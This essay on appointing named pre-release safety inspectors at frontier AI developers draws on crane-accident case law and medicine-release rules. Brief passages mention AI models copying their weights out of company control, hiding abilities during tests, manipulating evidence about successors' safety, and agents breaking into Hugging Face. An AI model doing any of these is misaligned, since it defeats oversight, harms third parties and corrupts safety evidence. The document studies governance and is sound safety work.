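# Designated Pre-Release Safety Inspectors at Frontier AI Developers

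## How an AI system reaches release, and where an inspector would stand

A designated pre-release safety inspector is a named person whom a company formally appoints to examine an AI system and report on or certify its condition before release. Release, which companies also call deployment, means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether the public or a few chosen customers. Other hazardous industries have similar roles. In AI, the role would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

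The reason to check a model before release is that its abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of text and other data; developers do not program them in one by one. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed out that dangerous abilities can therefore appear unexpectedly, that a developer cannot easily prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that the abilities may then spread further. They proposed that developers assess the risks before deployment, bring in outside experts, and use the results to decide whether to release the model without restriction, with safeguards, or not at all.

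### From the end of training to launch

Each developer writes its own rules for this check. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published a framework. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine state conditions under which the company would stop a planned deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

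Companies also revise these documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Legislators increasingly base reporting duties on the frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the twelve against 65 criteria. An inspector would have to judge a model against one of these frameworks, and would lack a clear standard if the framework were vague.

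OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes how it assesses a model before release. For example, it sorts a model's ability to help people attack computer systems into three tiers. A model in the middle tier can, for instance, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations as a proxy for the real danger and compares the scores with levels it has fixed in advance. A low score can help to rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also considers red-teaming (in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model), expert consultations, and slower, more expensive tests by outside organisations.

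OpenAI weighs all this evidence without a formula, describing its finding as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more from the model. Where it could not rule out that a model had reached a tier, it has treated the model as having reached it.

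The developer then adds safeguards in proportion to what the model can do. Anthropic lists classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and bounties for people who find ways around the protections. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is called residual risk. If OpenAI judges it too high, its framework rules out deployment until further safeguards reduce it. If OpenAI judges it acceptable, the company records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

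The evidence then moves up through the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses the residual risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. These arrangements may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

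A developer can release a model without opening it to everyone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which users reach a model that stays on the provider's machines, and notes that different levels of risk may call for different strategies. An objection to a release can therefore concern only its terms. At launch, the developer publishes a system card, which reports its test results and describes its safeguards. Outsiders can use the card to criticise the release and press for changes afterwards, but they receive it only after the company has decided to release the model.

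### Use inside the company before release

A developer's staff have usually worked with a model for some time before its launch. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, whether or not the model is later released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. The paper suggests that these periods have since shortened, and cites three weeks of testing for GPT-5. But that is only how long METR had access, and OpenAI may have used the model for longer.

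This period is risky because the model is often more capable than anything the public has, and some staff use versions without the public product's safety filters. The model and the people using it may also have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, relays OpenAI's account that employees can connect an internally deployed model to the internet, Slack and internal infrastructure, and that this raises the risk.

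Delaney and colleagues distinguish two ways harm could follow. The model may act harmfully on its own initiative, for instance by copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) outside the company's control, or by hiding abilities during tests. Alternatively, an employee or contractor may misuse or steal the model. Both could happen even if the company never released the model.

Internal use can also make the evidence for a later release decision unreliable. One of Anthropic's risk thresholds covers AI systems that are used extensively inside AI companies and could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about those successors' safety. The test results an inspector reads in the week before launch would come from systems that earlier models may have helped to build.

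Outside checks are most limited when a developer uses a system internally before release. Legal obligations apply mainly once a system is made available outside the company, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues, although rules in California, New York and the European Union now also address internal use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) likewise says that current external assurance largely does not cover internal use before release.

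OpenAI has begun to treat launch as too late a point to check a model's safety. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation even earlier, before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI concedes that such safety arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A pre-release inspector would still need to see the model early, ideally before its first internal use, even if they could block only its release.

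### Tester, inspector, decision owner, auditor

This path includes four different jobs, which people discussing AI safety often treat as one. Suppose a new model breaks into a well-defended test network in three of ten attempts.

The tester produces that figure. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object according to a procedure. The tester is responsible for the procedure, including whether the network resembled a real one, whether ten attempts were enough, and whether the model had the tools an attacker would give it. The tester does not decide whether three in ten is too many.

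The inspector decides what the figure means for the condition of the system. The same vocabulary defines inspection as examining an object and determining whether it conforms with detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement, with general requirements". A rule such as "residual risk within acceptable levels" is a general requirement, so the inspector of an AI model would usually have to rely on judgement. The inspector would weigh the test result against the safeguards, ask what nobody has tested, and say whether the model meets the standard.

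The decision owner approves the release and answers for it. This person may properly consider matters that do not concern the inspector, such as the benefit to users, the drawbacks of delay and what competitors are doing. The two judgements are closely related, and Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out the company's reasoning on its models' safety, cover both the level of risk and whether the benefits to the world justify it. If a company lets one person make both judgements, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the model met the standard or whether that person thought it worth releasing anyway.

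The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests its framework requires and whether the results reached the decision-makers unaltered. ISO/IEC lists management systems and processes, alongside products, as examples of what people audit. A consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is still carrying out a first-party activity, the same category as the company's own staff, so being an outsider in name is not enough for this job. The standard also distinguishes impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, from independence, which is freedom from another's control. An inspector on a developer's payroll may be impartial but cannot be independent of the developer in this sense. That is a reason to have an outside auditor as well as an inspector, and to give the inspector some protection from the people whose product is under examination.

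Actual arrangements don't fit these categories neatly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does much of what an inspector would do, but it is a committee and only makes recommendations. The responsibility section of the *Frontier Governance Framework* names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European Union, together with the Irish company's board. It names no individual, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. Outside assessors can also be hard to classify. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the research company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). This analysis, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is closer to testing than to audit.

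### The question and its parts

Should a frontier developer appoint one person to judge the condition of each system before release, tell them of the appointment, give them the power to hold the release, and make them answerable for neglecting the duty? A hold stops a release until a stated condition is met.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because California sued OpenAI in November, after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer. ITPro reports that the suit alleges some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same month, names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from within. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), published in October, argues that outside evaluators of this kind can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

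Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named owner, a person rather than a committee or job title, with defined authority, whom others can ask afterwards why the company went ahead. They argue that responsibility disappears in committees, but that naming an owner should not make one person carry the failure of a whole institution. Both points apply at least as strongly to an inspector, who would have a duty to find faults in a product they had neither made nor chosen to sell. Naming one person is also difficult in practice because the risks in OpenAI's framework include biological weapons, computer attacks and loss of control over the model itself, and hardly anyone is expert in all of them. One person could take responsibility for the overall judgement and rely on specialists for its parts, but would then depend heavily on what the specialists chose to pass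 on.

The role has four parts, and a company can supply some of them without the others.

- Designation is the formal choice of a person for the duty, together with telling that person of it. Without it, a company may believe that it has an inspector while the employee in question believes that the job is to run tests.
- Authority covers what the inspector can do on finding a fault, above all the power to hold a release. It also covers what happens on an override, when somebody else decides to release despite a hold or a written objection.
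- Inspection is the examination itself: what the inspector gets to see, for how long, and how much anyone can establish about a model with the methods now available.
- Accountability is what follows if the inspector neglects the duty. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate it from answerability, which is only having to explain oneself. A written record secures the explanation, but accountability begins when the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

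## What the law counts as appointing an inspector

Tacit designation is the claim that a company can appoint an inspector just by giving a capable person a job that customarily includes checking for danger, and assuming the person knows that it does. An American appeals court rejected this claim in a 1974 case about a crane. The ruling does not bind AI developers, but the court's reasoning was about how employees learn that a safety duty is theirs, and little of it is specific to cranes.

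The Secretary of Labor and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) took opposite sides in the case. The Secretary sets and enforces workplace safety rules through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHRC, a separate federal body, hears employers' challenges to the penalties.

### The crane at Glenwood Landing

In *Gerosa, Inc*, Commissioner Burch (1973) gave the Review Commission's account of the accident and attached the hearing judge's. On 6 October 1971, two Gerosa employees, a crane operator and an oiler, who lubricated and looked after the machine, brought a rented crane to a power plant under construction at Glenwood Landing, New York. The operator raised the boom, the crane's lifting arm, but it fell to the ground when he tried to lower it. The crew called a mechanic from the rental company, but the oiler adjusted the brake band before the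 mechanic arrived. The mechanic found nothing wrong, said "That's fine" and left after watching the crane work. The crew lifted one steel column before high winds stopped them.

The next morning the oiler ran his usual test. He started the motor, then raised, lowered and swung the boom with nothing on it, and the crane behaved normally. The operator then picked up the day's first column, and the boom ran out of control as he lowered it. The column struck a concrete pier, came loose and killed a man on the site.

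On 8 October the crane manufacturer's representative climbed into the cab and immediately saw a clevis, a U-shaped coupling, hanging loose with its pin missing. The clevis should have connected a lever to the safety pawl, a catch that holds the boom if the brakes fail. When investigators removed the brake bands, they found what looked like dark, heavy grease in the linings.

A federal regulation required the employer to "designate a competent person" to inspect all machinery before and during each use, and to repair any deficiency before using it again. The Secretary of Labor cited Gerosa for breaking this rule and proposed a $400 penalty.

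### The judge, the Commission and the court

Joseph Chalk, the judge who heard the evidence, upheld the penalty in July 1972. He relied on the operator's testimony that neither he nor the oiler had the job of inspecting the crane. The oiler checked the oil, greased the fittings and test-ran the boom. Gerosa replied that it had designated both men. Chalk found this "incredible", because an employer could then comply with the rule without telling its inspectors that they had been appointed or what their duties were. He thought the rule could prevent accidents only if it required "specific and positive action" from the employer.

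The Review Commission overturned his decision and made a good case for doing so. Nobody disputed that the two men were competent. Witnesses who knew the trade testified, in effect, that a company which assigns an operator and an oiler to a crane thereby assigns them to inspect it, and Burch found that Gerosa and its crew knew and accepted the practice of checking the machine before use. The men had also acted like inspectors on 6 October, when they checked the crane, found a fault, made an adjustment and sent for a mechanic. On this view, a formal notice would only have told two experienced workers what they already knew, and the Secretary was punishing the company for missing paperwork. Burch held that the assignment was a designation, "albeit not specifically stated". He added that the rule called for a reasonable inspection, because a duty to find every defect would make the employer liable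 for any accident.

The Commission relied on this reading again a few months later. A crane company's own inspection had found a brace missing, but the company decided the crane was safe without it and carried on. Cleary (1973), in *Winslow Crane Service, Inc*, held that these actions satisfied the requirement to designate a competent person. He did not identify that person, so under tacit designation an employer could comply even if nobody could name its inspector afterwards.

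The Secretary took the Gerosa case to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which restored the penalty. Writing for the court in *Brennan v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, Feinberg (1974) said that in ordinary usage, to designate someone "connotes formal selection and notification", and Gerosa had done neither. He gave more weight to the law's purpose, which was to prevent accidents. If designation could be tacit, the employee everyone relied on might not know of the duty. However strong a trade's custom, some workers will be inexperienced or inclined to neglect inspection, and only an explicit instruction offers any assurance that they will take the duty seriously.

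Feinberg's remaining reason was that, under the Commission's reading, a company could comply by relying on its employees' competence and on industry custom "without inquiry". Gerosa had done much the same, since its own witness testified that the company knew of the men's qualifications only from their union. But Congress had placed final responsibility on the employer and had passed the law partly because it was dissatisfied with existing industry practice. The court therefore held that an employer designates an inspector only if it "explicitly informs him of the existence and nature of his inspection duties".

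The testimony supports the court on the point where the Commission seemed strongest. Gerosa's only witness, the rental company's manager, said that all operators and oilers were responsible for checking the entire crane. The operator said that he was not, so two experienced people in the same trade disagreed about whether the duty existed. The manager also said that the missing pin was not on his company's checklist and that "you don't inspect for that one pin". The crew's work on both mornings was closer to testing than to inspection. They ran the boom to see whether it worked, and nobody was assigned to consider what the run would fail to reveal.

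The ruling is narrow in some respects. It interprets one word in one regulation, over a $400 penalty that fell on the company and not on either employee. The court did not decide whether the test run was an adequate inspection. Feinberg called the Secretary's argument on this point "a strong one" because both expert mechanics agreed that anybody could have seen that the pin was missing. The court also did not find that a notice would have saved the man's life. Chalk inferred that a designated inspector would probably have found the defects. However, Feinberg pointed out that OSHA had issued many similar regulations, so the meaning of the word mattered well beyond cranes.

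### What later cases added

The Commission reluctantly accepted the court's reading within a year. Martin Iron Works, which was building a casino in Nevada, had never officially designated a crane inspector, but its crew inspected the crane before each use. Van Namee (1975), in *Martin Iron Works, Inc*, held that the company had broken the rule, but called the violation "technical at best" and imposed no penalty. The case illustrates the fairest objection to *Gerosa*, that failing to officially designate an inspector may harm nobody if people do the inspections anyway. But an employer usually learns whether a customary check is reliable only when somebody skips it.

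By the 1990s the Commission had become stricter. In *Secretary of Labor v. Halmar Corp. and Defoe Corp., a Joint Venture* (OSHRC 1997), a crane reversing along the New York Thruway with its boom fully extended came too close to an overhead wire, and a worker was electrocuted. A rule required the employer to designate someone to watch the clearance. The company argued that two men walking near the crane were its spotters. One had said he did not think watching for wires was his job, because the foreman had told him only to move cones and barrels. The Commission held that whether the men could have acted as spotters was irrelevant, because the employer had to take affirmative action to appoint one. It imposed a $5,000 penalty for this failure alone.

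Halmar and DeFoe had a written safety manual that called for a spotter. They kept it in their offices and at each site but did not circulate it to employees, and one superintendent thought the spotter rule was unwritten. Having a policy that someone will hold a duty is therefore not the same as telling a particular person that they hold it. The same would be true of an AI developer's safety framework, even a published one.

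A worker can also partly understand a duty and then drop it, as happened in the Fifth Circuit case *Mica Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2002). A highway crew in Texas was removing concrete barriers with a leased truck-mounted crane. The foreman told a worker named Kugler to assist the crane operator and the truck's driver, and Kugler took this to include watching for power lines. The operator said he did not want the help, so Kugler went back to handling the barriers. The crane's cable touched a power line, and the foreman and the operator both died.

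The court called the foreman's instruction "a vague direction". It accepted the Secretary's view that a designated employee must at least understand that the duty lasts as long as the danger does. Kugler had the right idea of the job, but no one had told him or the operator that a colleague could not relieve him of it.

In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Mica Corporation, and its successors*, the company had also argued before the hearing judge that the crane operator was himself the observer, because he could see the lines and signal to the driver. The judge answered that being in a position to watch is not the same as having the duty to watch. Mica's risk manager testified that every employee on the site had a duty to check for hazards. Many organisations say something similar about safety, but no one on the crew that day had been given the specific job of watching the lines.

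The cases suggest that an employer may be able to rely on another company's inspector if it knows that the company has given someone the duty to inspect. In OSHRC's *George B. Gaines, doing business as Western Steel Company* (1977), a Texas steel company leased a crane with its operator, knowing that the leasing company had a policy of designating the operator to inspect. The judge decided that the steel company had adopted him as its own inspector. The Commission let the decision stand without reviewing it, so it carries limited weight. In Texas highway work a generation later, by contrast, no company had told the leased operator that he was the observer. By the same reasoning, a developer that relies on an outside evaluator would need to know that the evaluator had given someone the duty to inspect this model, and not merely that the evaluator had a contract to run tests on it.

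The law is less settled where a rule does not contain the word "designate". One such safety rule, at issue in OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Beta Construction Company*, required a competent person to monitor a roofing crew. The foreman left two men to finish a job and told them "you got to mind the job today", which one of them took to mean that they should watch each other. The Commission accepted that this man was his colleague's monitor and declined to decide whether the employer had to appoint him formally.

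It still found a violation, because the monitor was on his hands and knees smoothing out roofing paper when his colleague went over the edge. A monitor can know his duty and still be too busy to perform it. The later version of the roofing rule addresses both problems. According to Southern Utah University's *Safety Monitoring by a Competent Person*, employers who use a safety monitoring system must designate the monitor, who must have no other duties that could distract from monitoring.

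### Designated and competent persons

OSHA's definitions do not settle the question in *Gerosa*. Its construction rules treat a designated person as the same as an authorised person. Alotto explains in *Designated vs. Authorized vs. Competent vs. Qualified Persons* that this means someone "approved or assigned by the employer" to a specific type of duty or a particular place. Feinberg found that this definition left open whether the employer must tell the employee. Under the general industry rule for overhead cranes, according to J. J. Keller's *Who is qualified to inspect an overhead crane* (2026), the employer selects or assigns someone "as being qualified to perform specific duties". This adds a judgement about the person's ability, but it too leaves out notice to the employee.

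A competent person must meet a different test. Safety+Health's *OSHA standards and the ‘competent person’* defines one as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards and who has authorisation "to take prompt corrective measures to eliminate them". An employee who can recognise a danger but has to ask somebody else to deal with it does not qualify, however expert they are. OSHA's *Requirements for being designated a competent person under Part 1926 Subpart L*, a letter about scaffolds, explains that the criteria depend on the situation and that the person needs training or knowledge in the relevant areas.

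No official body awards competent-person status. When a man in Minnesota asked in 1977 how the Department of Labor could recognise him as a competent person, OSHA replied that the employer assigns or approves one. Job titles do not confer the status either. The current crane rule, reproduced in *Cranes & Derricks in Construction*, defines the director of a crane's assembly as whoever meets the rule's requirements, "irrespective of the person's formal job title". A title such as "head of AI safety" would therefore by itself be weak evidence that someone holds the status.

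The standard requires both competence and designation, and an employer can meet one requirement without the other. Everyone agreed that Gerosa's crew were competent, but the company had not designated them. An employer could also send a formal notice to someone who lacks the knowledge or authority to do the work. To meet the whole standard, an AI developer would have to choose an able person, give that person the power to correct the problems they find, and tell them that the duty is theirs.

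### The British inspector's warrant

*Gerosa* requires an explicit notice but not a written one. British law is stricter for public inspectors, who enforce health and safety law from outside the company. The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 requires each of them to have a written instrument of appointment, known as a warrant. *Guidance on the appointment of Local Authority Inspectors*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains how local councils should issue these warrants.

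The warrant lists the inspector's powers, and the inspector may use no others. The council should include only powers for which the inspector is qualified, and withdraw them when they are no longer valid. It should also make sure whoever signs the warrant has authority to do so, because someone may later challenge the appointment. Inspectors should be able to produce the warrant, or an authenticated copy, on request.

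The document is therefore useful to people other than the inspector. A factory manager who doubts that a visitor may enter or take samples can ask to see it. Inside an AI developer, a research team might similarly question a colleague's right to see unreleased test results. Companies also make written appointments, such as the delegations of safety duties that French and Italian law recognise.

Section 26 of the Act also allows a council to pay the damages, costs and expenses if someone sues an inspector over an official act. The council must be satisfied that the inspector honestly believed that the act was within their powers and that their duty required or entitled them to do it. Because the council is not obliged to pay, HSE recommends that every council adopt a statement committing itself to use this power. Inspectors then know, before making a difficult decision, that the council will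 cover them if these conditions are met.

HSE's model statement does not indemnify an inspector who was "wilfully acting against instructions". That condition is reasonable for a council, which has no stake in the factory its inspector visits. It would be dangerous in a company that inspects its own product, because a manager could instruct an inspector to approve an AI model, and an inspector who refused would lose the indemnity. Indemnity matters more where inspectors can be personally liable, as mine examiners in the United States can be.

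### From job description to notice

Suppose that an AI developer hires someone under this job description:

> As Evaluation Lead, Frontier Models, you will lead our dangerous-capability evaluations before major launches, working closely with research, product and policy teams. You will write up the results for the system card and help ensure that we release our models responsibly.

The description fails the *Gerosa* test, although it is realistic and a good candidate might well do everything an inspector should. It makes the lead responsible for running evaluations and writing up the results, which is a tester's work, much as the oiler's work was to grease the fittings and run the boom. It does not make the lead responsible for deciding whether a model is fit for release. The closest it comes is "help to ensure", which is as vague as the foreman's direction to Kugler. The lead also cannot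 tell from it which launches are major, or whether the work ends when the results go to the product team.

If a release went wrong, the company might argue that everyone in the industry knows an evaluation lead checks models for safety. The Commission made the same argument about cranes, but it is weaker here because the crane trade had a long-standing practice that witnesses could describe. AI developers divide the work in different ways, and at OpenAI a committee, not the head of evaluations, assesses the remaining risk.

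A notice that passes might read as follows.

> To the Evaluation Lead, by name, from the Chief Executive: From today you are the pre-release inspector for Model A and every later version we propose to release. This duty is separate from your work as Evaluation Lead. Before each release you must examine the model, with the safeguards it will have at launch, and decide whether it meets our safety framework. You must look beyond the tests your own team has run and tell me in writing what you found, what you could not examine, and what you decided. Your duty begins before our staff first use the model for real work and lasts until its release. If we change the model or its safeguards after your examination, you must examine them again. No colleague can excuse you from this duty, and only I can end it, in writing. You may see any test result and question any member of staff about the model. If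 you find a fault, you may hold the release until we have corrected it. You may rely on specialists in biology, computer security and other fields, but the overall judgement is yours. Your deputy, whom I have notified separately, takes over in your absence. You will have no other duties in the three weeks before a planned release. If anyone brings a claim against you over this work, the company will pay the damages and costs, provided you honestly believed you were acting within your powers and your duty.

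*Gerosa* strictly requires only the first two clauses, which tell the lead that the duty exists and what it is. Clause 3 addresses the problem in the *Mica* case, where a colleague waved the observer away. Clause 4 gives the lead the authority that OSHA expects a competent person to have. The deputy in clause 5 holds the duty when the lead is away. Safety+Health advises employers to tell their staff who the competent person is, so the company should also circulate the notice. Clause 6 comes from the roofing rule. Three weeks is an arbitrary figure, and a real developer would have to work out how long an examination takes. Clause 7 adapts the British indemnity but leaves out the exception for acting against instructions.

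The lead's signature would show that they had received the notice, but not that they had understood it. Halmar and DeFoe asked their employees to sign sheets after safety talks. The crane operator said the talks were not real meetings and that he sometimes only glanced at the paper. Another man did not remember the sheet he had signed about three weeks before his colleague died, which covered high voltage, cranes and electrocution. The chief executive would do better to go through the notice with the lead in person and ask them to explain, in their own words, what they would do if they found a fault the day before launch.

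## What authority an inspector needs to hold a release

If an AI developer gives its inspector only a general power to hold a release until the company corrects a fault, it leaves unclear whether a missing test justifies a hold, whether the chief executive may release the model anyway, and who decides when the fault is corrected. Other industries have had to resolve these questions, and the European Union's rules for releasing medicines settle most of them.

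### How the EU releases a batch of medicine

In the EU, a manufacturer may not sell a batch of medicine until a named individual, the Qualified Person, has certified it. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. The European Parliament adopted a replacement for this directive on 25 November 2026, but most of the new rules will apply only 24 months after they enter into force, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026).

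After a factory makes and tests a batch of paracetamol tablets, the batch must stay on the site or travel under quarantine to another approved site until the Qualified Person certifies it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which explains how to apply the directive, calls for safeguards that keep uncertified batches away from saleable stock, such as separate storage or a validated computer system. The Qualified Person decides whether the factory made and checked the batch as its licence and good manufacturing practice require. If it did, they sign and date a certificate for that batch and enter it in a register, which the company must keep available to the authorities for at least five years.

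One person could not do all of this work. The Commission lists 21 tasks that the Qualified Person is responsible for but may delegate, including audits of suppliers and checks that records are complete. They must personally ensure only that the company's manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the register contains the entry. For everything else they may rely on the company's quality system, provided they have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". An inspector at an AI developer who relies on specialists in biology or computer security would need the same assurance.

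American drug law gives a similar power to a group. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every drug manufacturer to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products. The unit also approves or rejects the procedures that affect a drug's quality, so production managers cannot get a weak batch through by rewriting the test. The company must put the unit's responsibilities in writing, but it does not have to name a person to hold them.

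Both models have an advantage that AI developers lack. Each batch of tablets should match the last and meet the specification in the licence. An inspector at an AI developer examines something new each time against a much vaguer standard, so colleagues will find it easier to dispute a refusal.

### What starts a hold

The most important choice is whether a release needs the inspector's signature or can go ahead unless the inspector objects. Both rules have the same result once the inspector has finished the work and reached a view. But when the inspector is ill, is still waiting for a test result, or has doubts but does not want a confrontation, the model is released unless a signature is required.

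The medicine rules require a signature and enforce it with a physical or electronic barrier. A developer could do the same by setting up its systems so that nobody can offer a new model to customers until the inspector has entered an approval. But an inspector could then delay a release indefinitely by doing nothing. A deadline for a written answer would deal with this, as long as a missed deadline passes the decision to the inspector's deputy and does not count as approval.

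Under a signature rule, every release begins on hold, but the company should still agree beforehand on what would make the inspector refuse. Some triggers can be numerical. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare these to the limits at which stock exchanges suspend trading, which the exchanges set while markets are calm so that nobody has to decide during a panic. A developer might require the inspector to refuse if a model breaks into a hardened test network in more than one of ten attempts. Missing evidence should also be a trigger. If nobody has tested the final version with its safeguards on, or if a team has withheld results, the inspector has no basis for signing.

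No list of triggers will cover everything, so the inspector also needs discretion to refuse a release on professional judgement, giving reasons. Other employees need a way to raise the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might run a single project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. She recommends letting technical staff, as well as leaders, start an emergency pause. She also wants staff to report a dangerous ability at a lower level than the one that would trigger a pause, so that leaders have time to act.

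### Who may override it, and how it ends

The Commission's guidance contains no procedure for overriding a Qualified Person. A sales director may argue with them, but the batch stays in quarantine without a certificate. The company could try to replace them with someone easier to persuade, but the directive makes this harder to do quietly, because the manufacturer must notify the authorities of such changes, and do so immediately if the replacement is unexpected.

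An AI developer probably needs a way to override an inspector's hold, because the inspector has to judge without a specification and will sometimes be wrong. Delay can also do harm, for instance when the held version fixes a security flaw in the model customers already use. But if the head of the product can override the inspector, the hold is little more than advice. The power should belong to a board committee or to someone senior who is not responsible for the release decision, and whoever uses it should have to answer the inspector's reasons in writing before the release.

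Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company complete a record of every consequential decision before acting on it. The company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the objection, and whether the decision could still be undone. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely. This could protect an engineer who warned a designated inspector, though it would not hide the inspector, whom everyone in the company knows.

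A hold also needs a stated condition for ending it. Nuclear companies work to a quality standard reproduced by EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors. It requires that quality staff be able to ensure that further processing, installation or use of a faulty item is controlled until the company has properly dealt with the fault. The record of a hold on an AI model might read as follows.

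> On 4 May the inspector refused to approve the release of Model A, version 3. The model broke into our hardened test network in three of ten attempts, and nobody has repeated the test with the new safeguards on. The hold ends when the security team has run the test thirty times with the safeguards on and the model has failed every time, or when the inspector accepts other evidence in writing. The chair of the board's safety committee may override this hold, but she must first reply to these reasons in writing and sign the reply herself.

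The condition is specific enough for a third person to check whether the company has met it. This protects the inspector if the product team claims the problem is solved, and protects the product team if the inspector keeps adding demands. Meeting the condition doesn't prove that the model is safe, because even thirty failed attempts in a row are compatible with a true success rate of almost one in ten.

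Not every irregularity should block a release. Under the Commission's guidance, a Qualified Person may certify a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process if the medicine still meets its registered specifications. The company must investigate thoroughly, correct the root cause and conclude that the effect on the batch is negligible. An AI inspector could treat a skipped test the same way and ask whether other evidence covers the same danger. The inspector, not the team that skipped the test, should decide whether it does.

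### What the power depends on

A company can grant all these powers on paper to someone who cannot use them in practice. French and Italian courts have long dealt with this problem, because employers accused of breaking safety law often say they had delegated the duty to an employee. The criminal chamber of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, set out its test in a group of rulings on 11 March 1993. Under that test, the head of a business who took no personal part in an offence can escape liability by proving that they had delegated the duty to someone with the competence, authority and means to carry it out.

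Italy has put similar conditions into legislation. Under Article 16 of Legislative Decree 81 of 2008, the employer must delegate in writing, with a verifiable date, and the employee must accept in writing. The employee must have the professional skill and experience the task requires. The employer must give the employee the necessary powers of organisation, management and control, and the freedom to spend what the task requires. The employer must also publicise the delegation and continue to supervise the employee. Article 17 forbids the employer to delegate some duties, including the overall assessment of risks.

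Under these rules, an employer who appoints a figurehead keeps the liability, so employers have a good reason to give the appointee real power. An AI developer could apply the same standard to its inspector. An inspector who must ask the head of research for computing time to repeat a test lacks the means, and one who must ask the head of product for permission to refuse a release lacks the authority.

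The inspector also needs access to evidence that nobody has selected for them. The American quality control unit has the authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred, or that any errors were fully investigated. It must also have access to adequate laboratory facilities, so it does not depend on the factory's account of its own work. For an AI model, the equivalents would be full test transcripts, the model in the form customers will use, and enough computing power and staff to run further tests.

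Competence is harder to specify. The EU directive normally requires a Qualified Person to have completed at least four years of university study in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, followed by two years of practical experience with licensed manufacturers. The Commission adds that they must have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for and be able to prove they have kept up their training. Nobody has settled on an equivalent education for AI inspectors. A developer could at least write down what knowledge it expects and let outsiders judge whether its appointee has it.

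Time is likely to be the inspector's scarcest resource, because inspection comes at the end of a schedule that others have already overrun. American nuclear law addresses this problem in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. Staff who check that others have done safety-related work correctly must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (quoted in Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC] slides, 2009). The NRC uses almost the same words for the transport of radioactive material.

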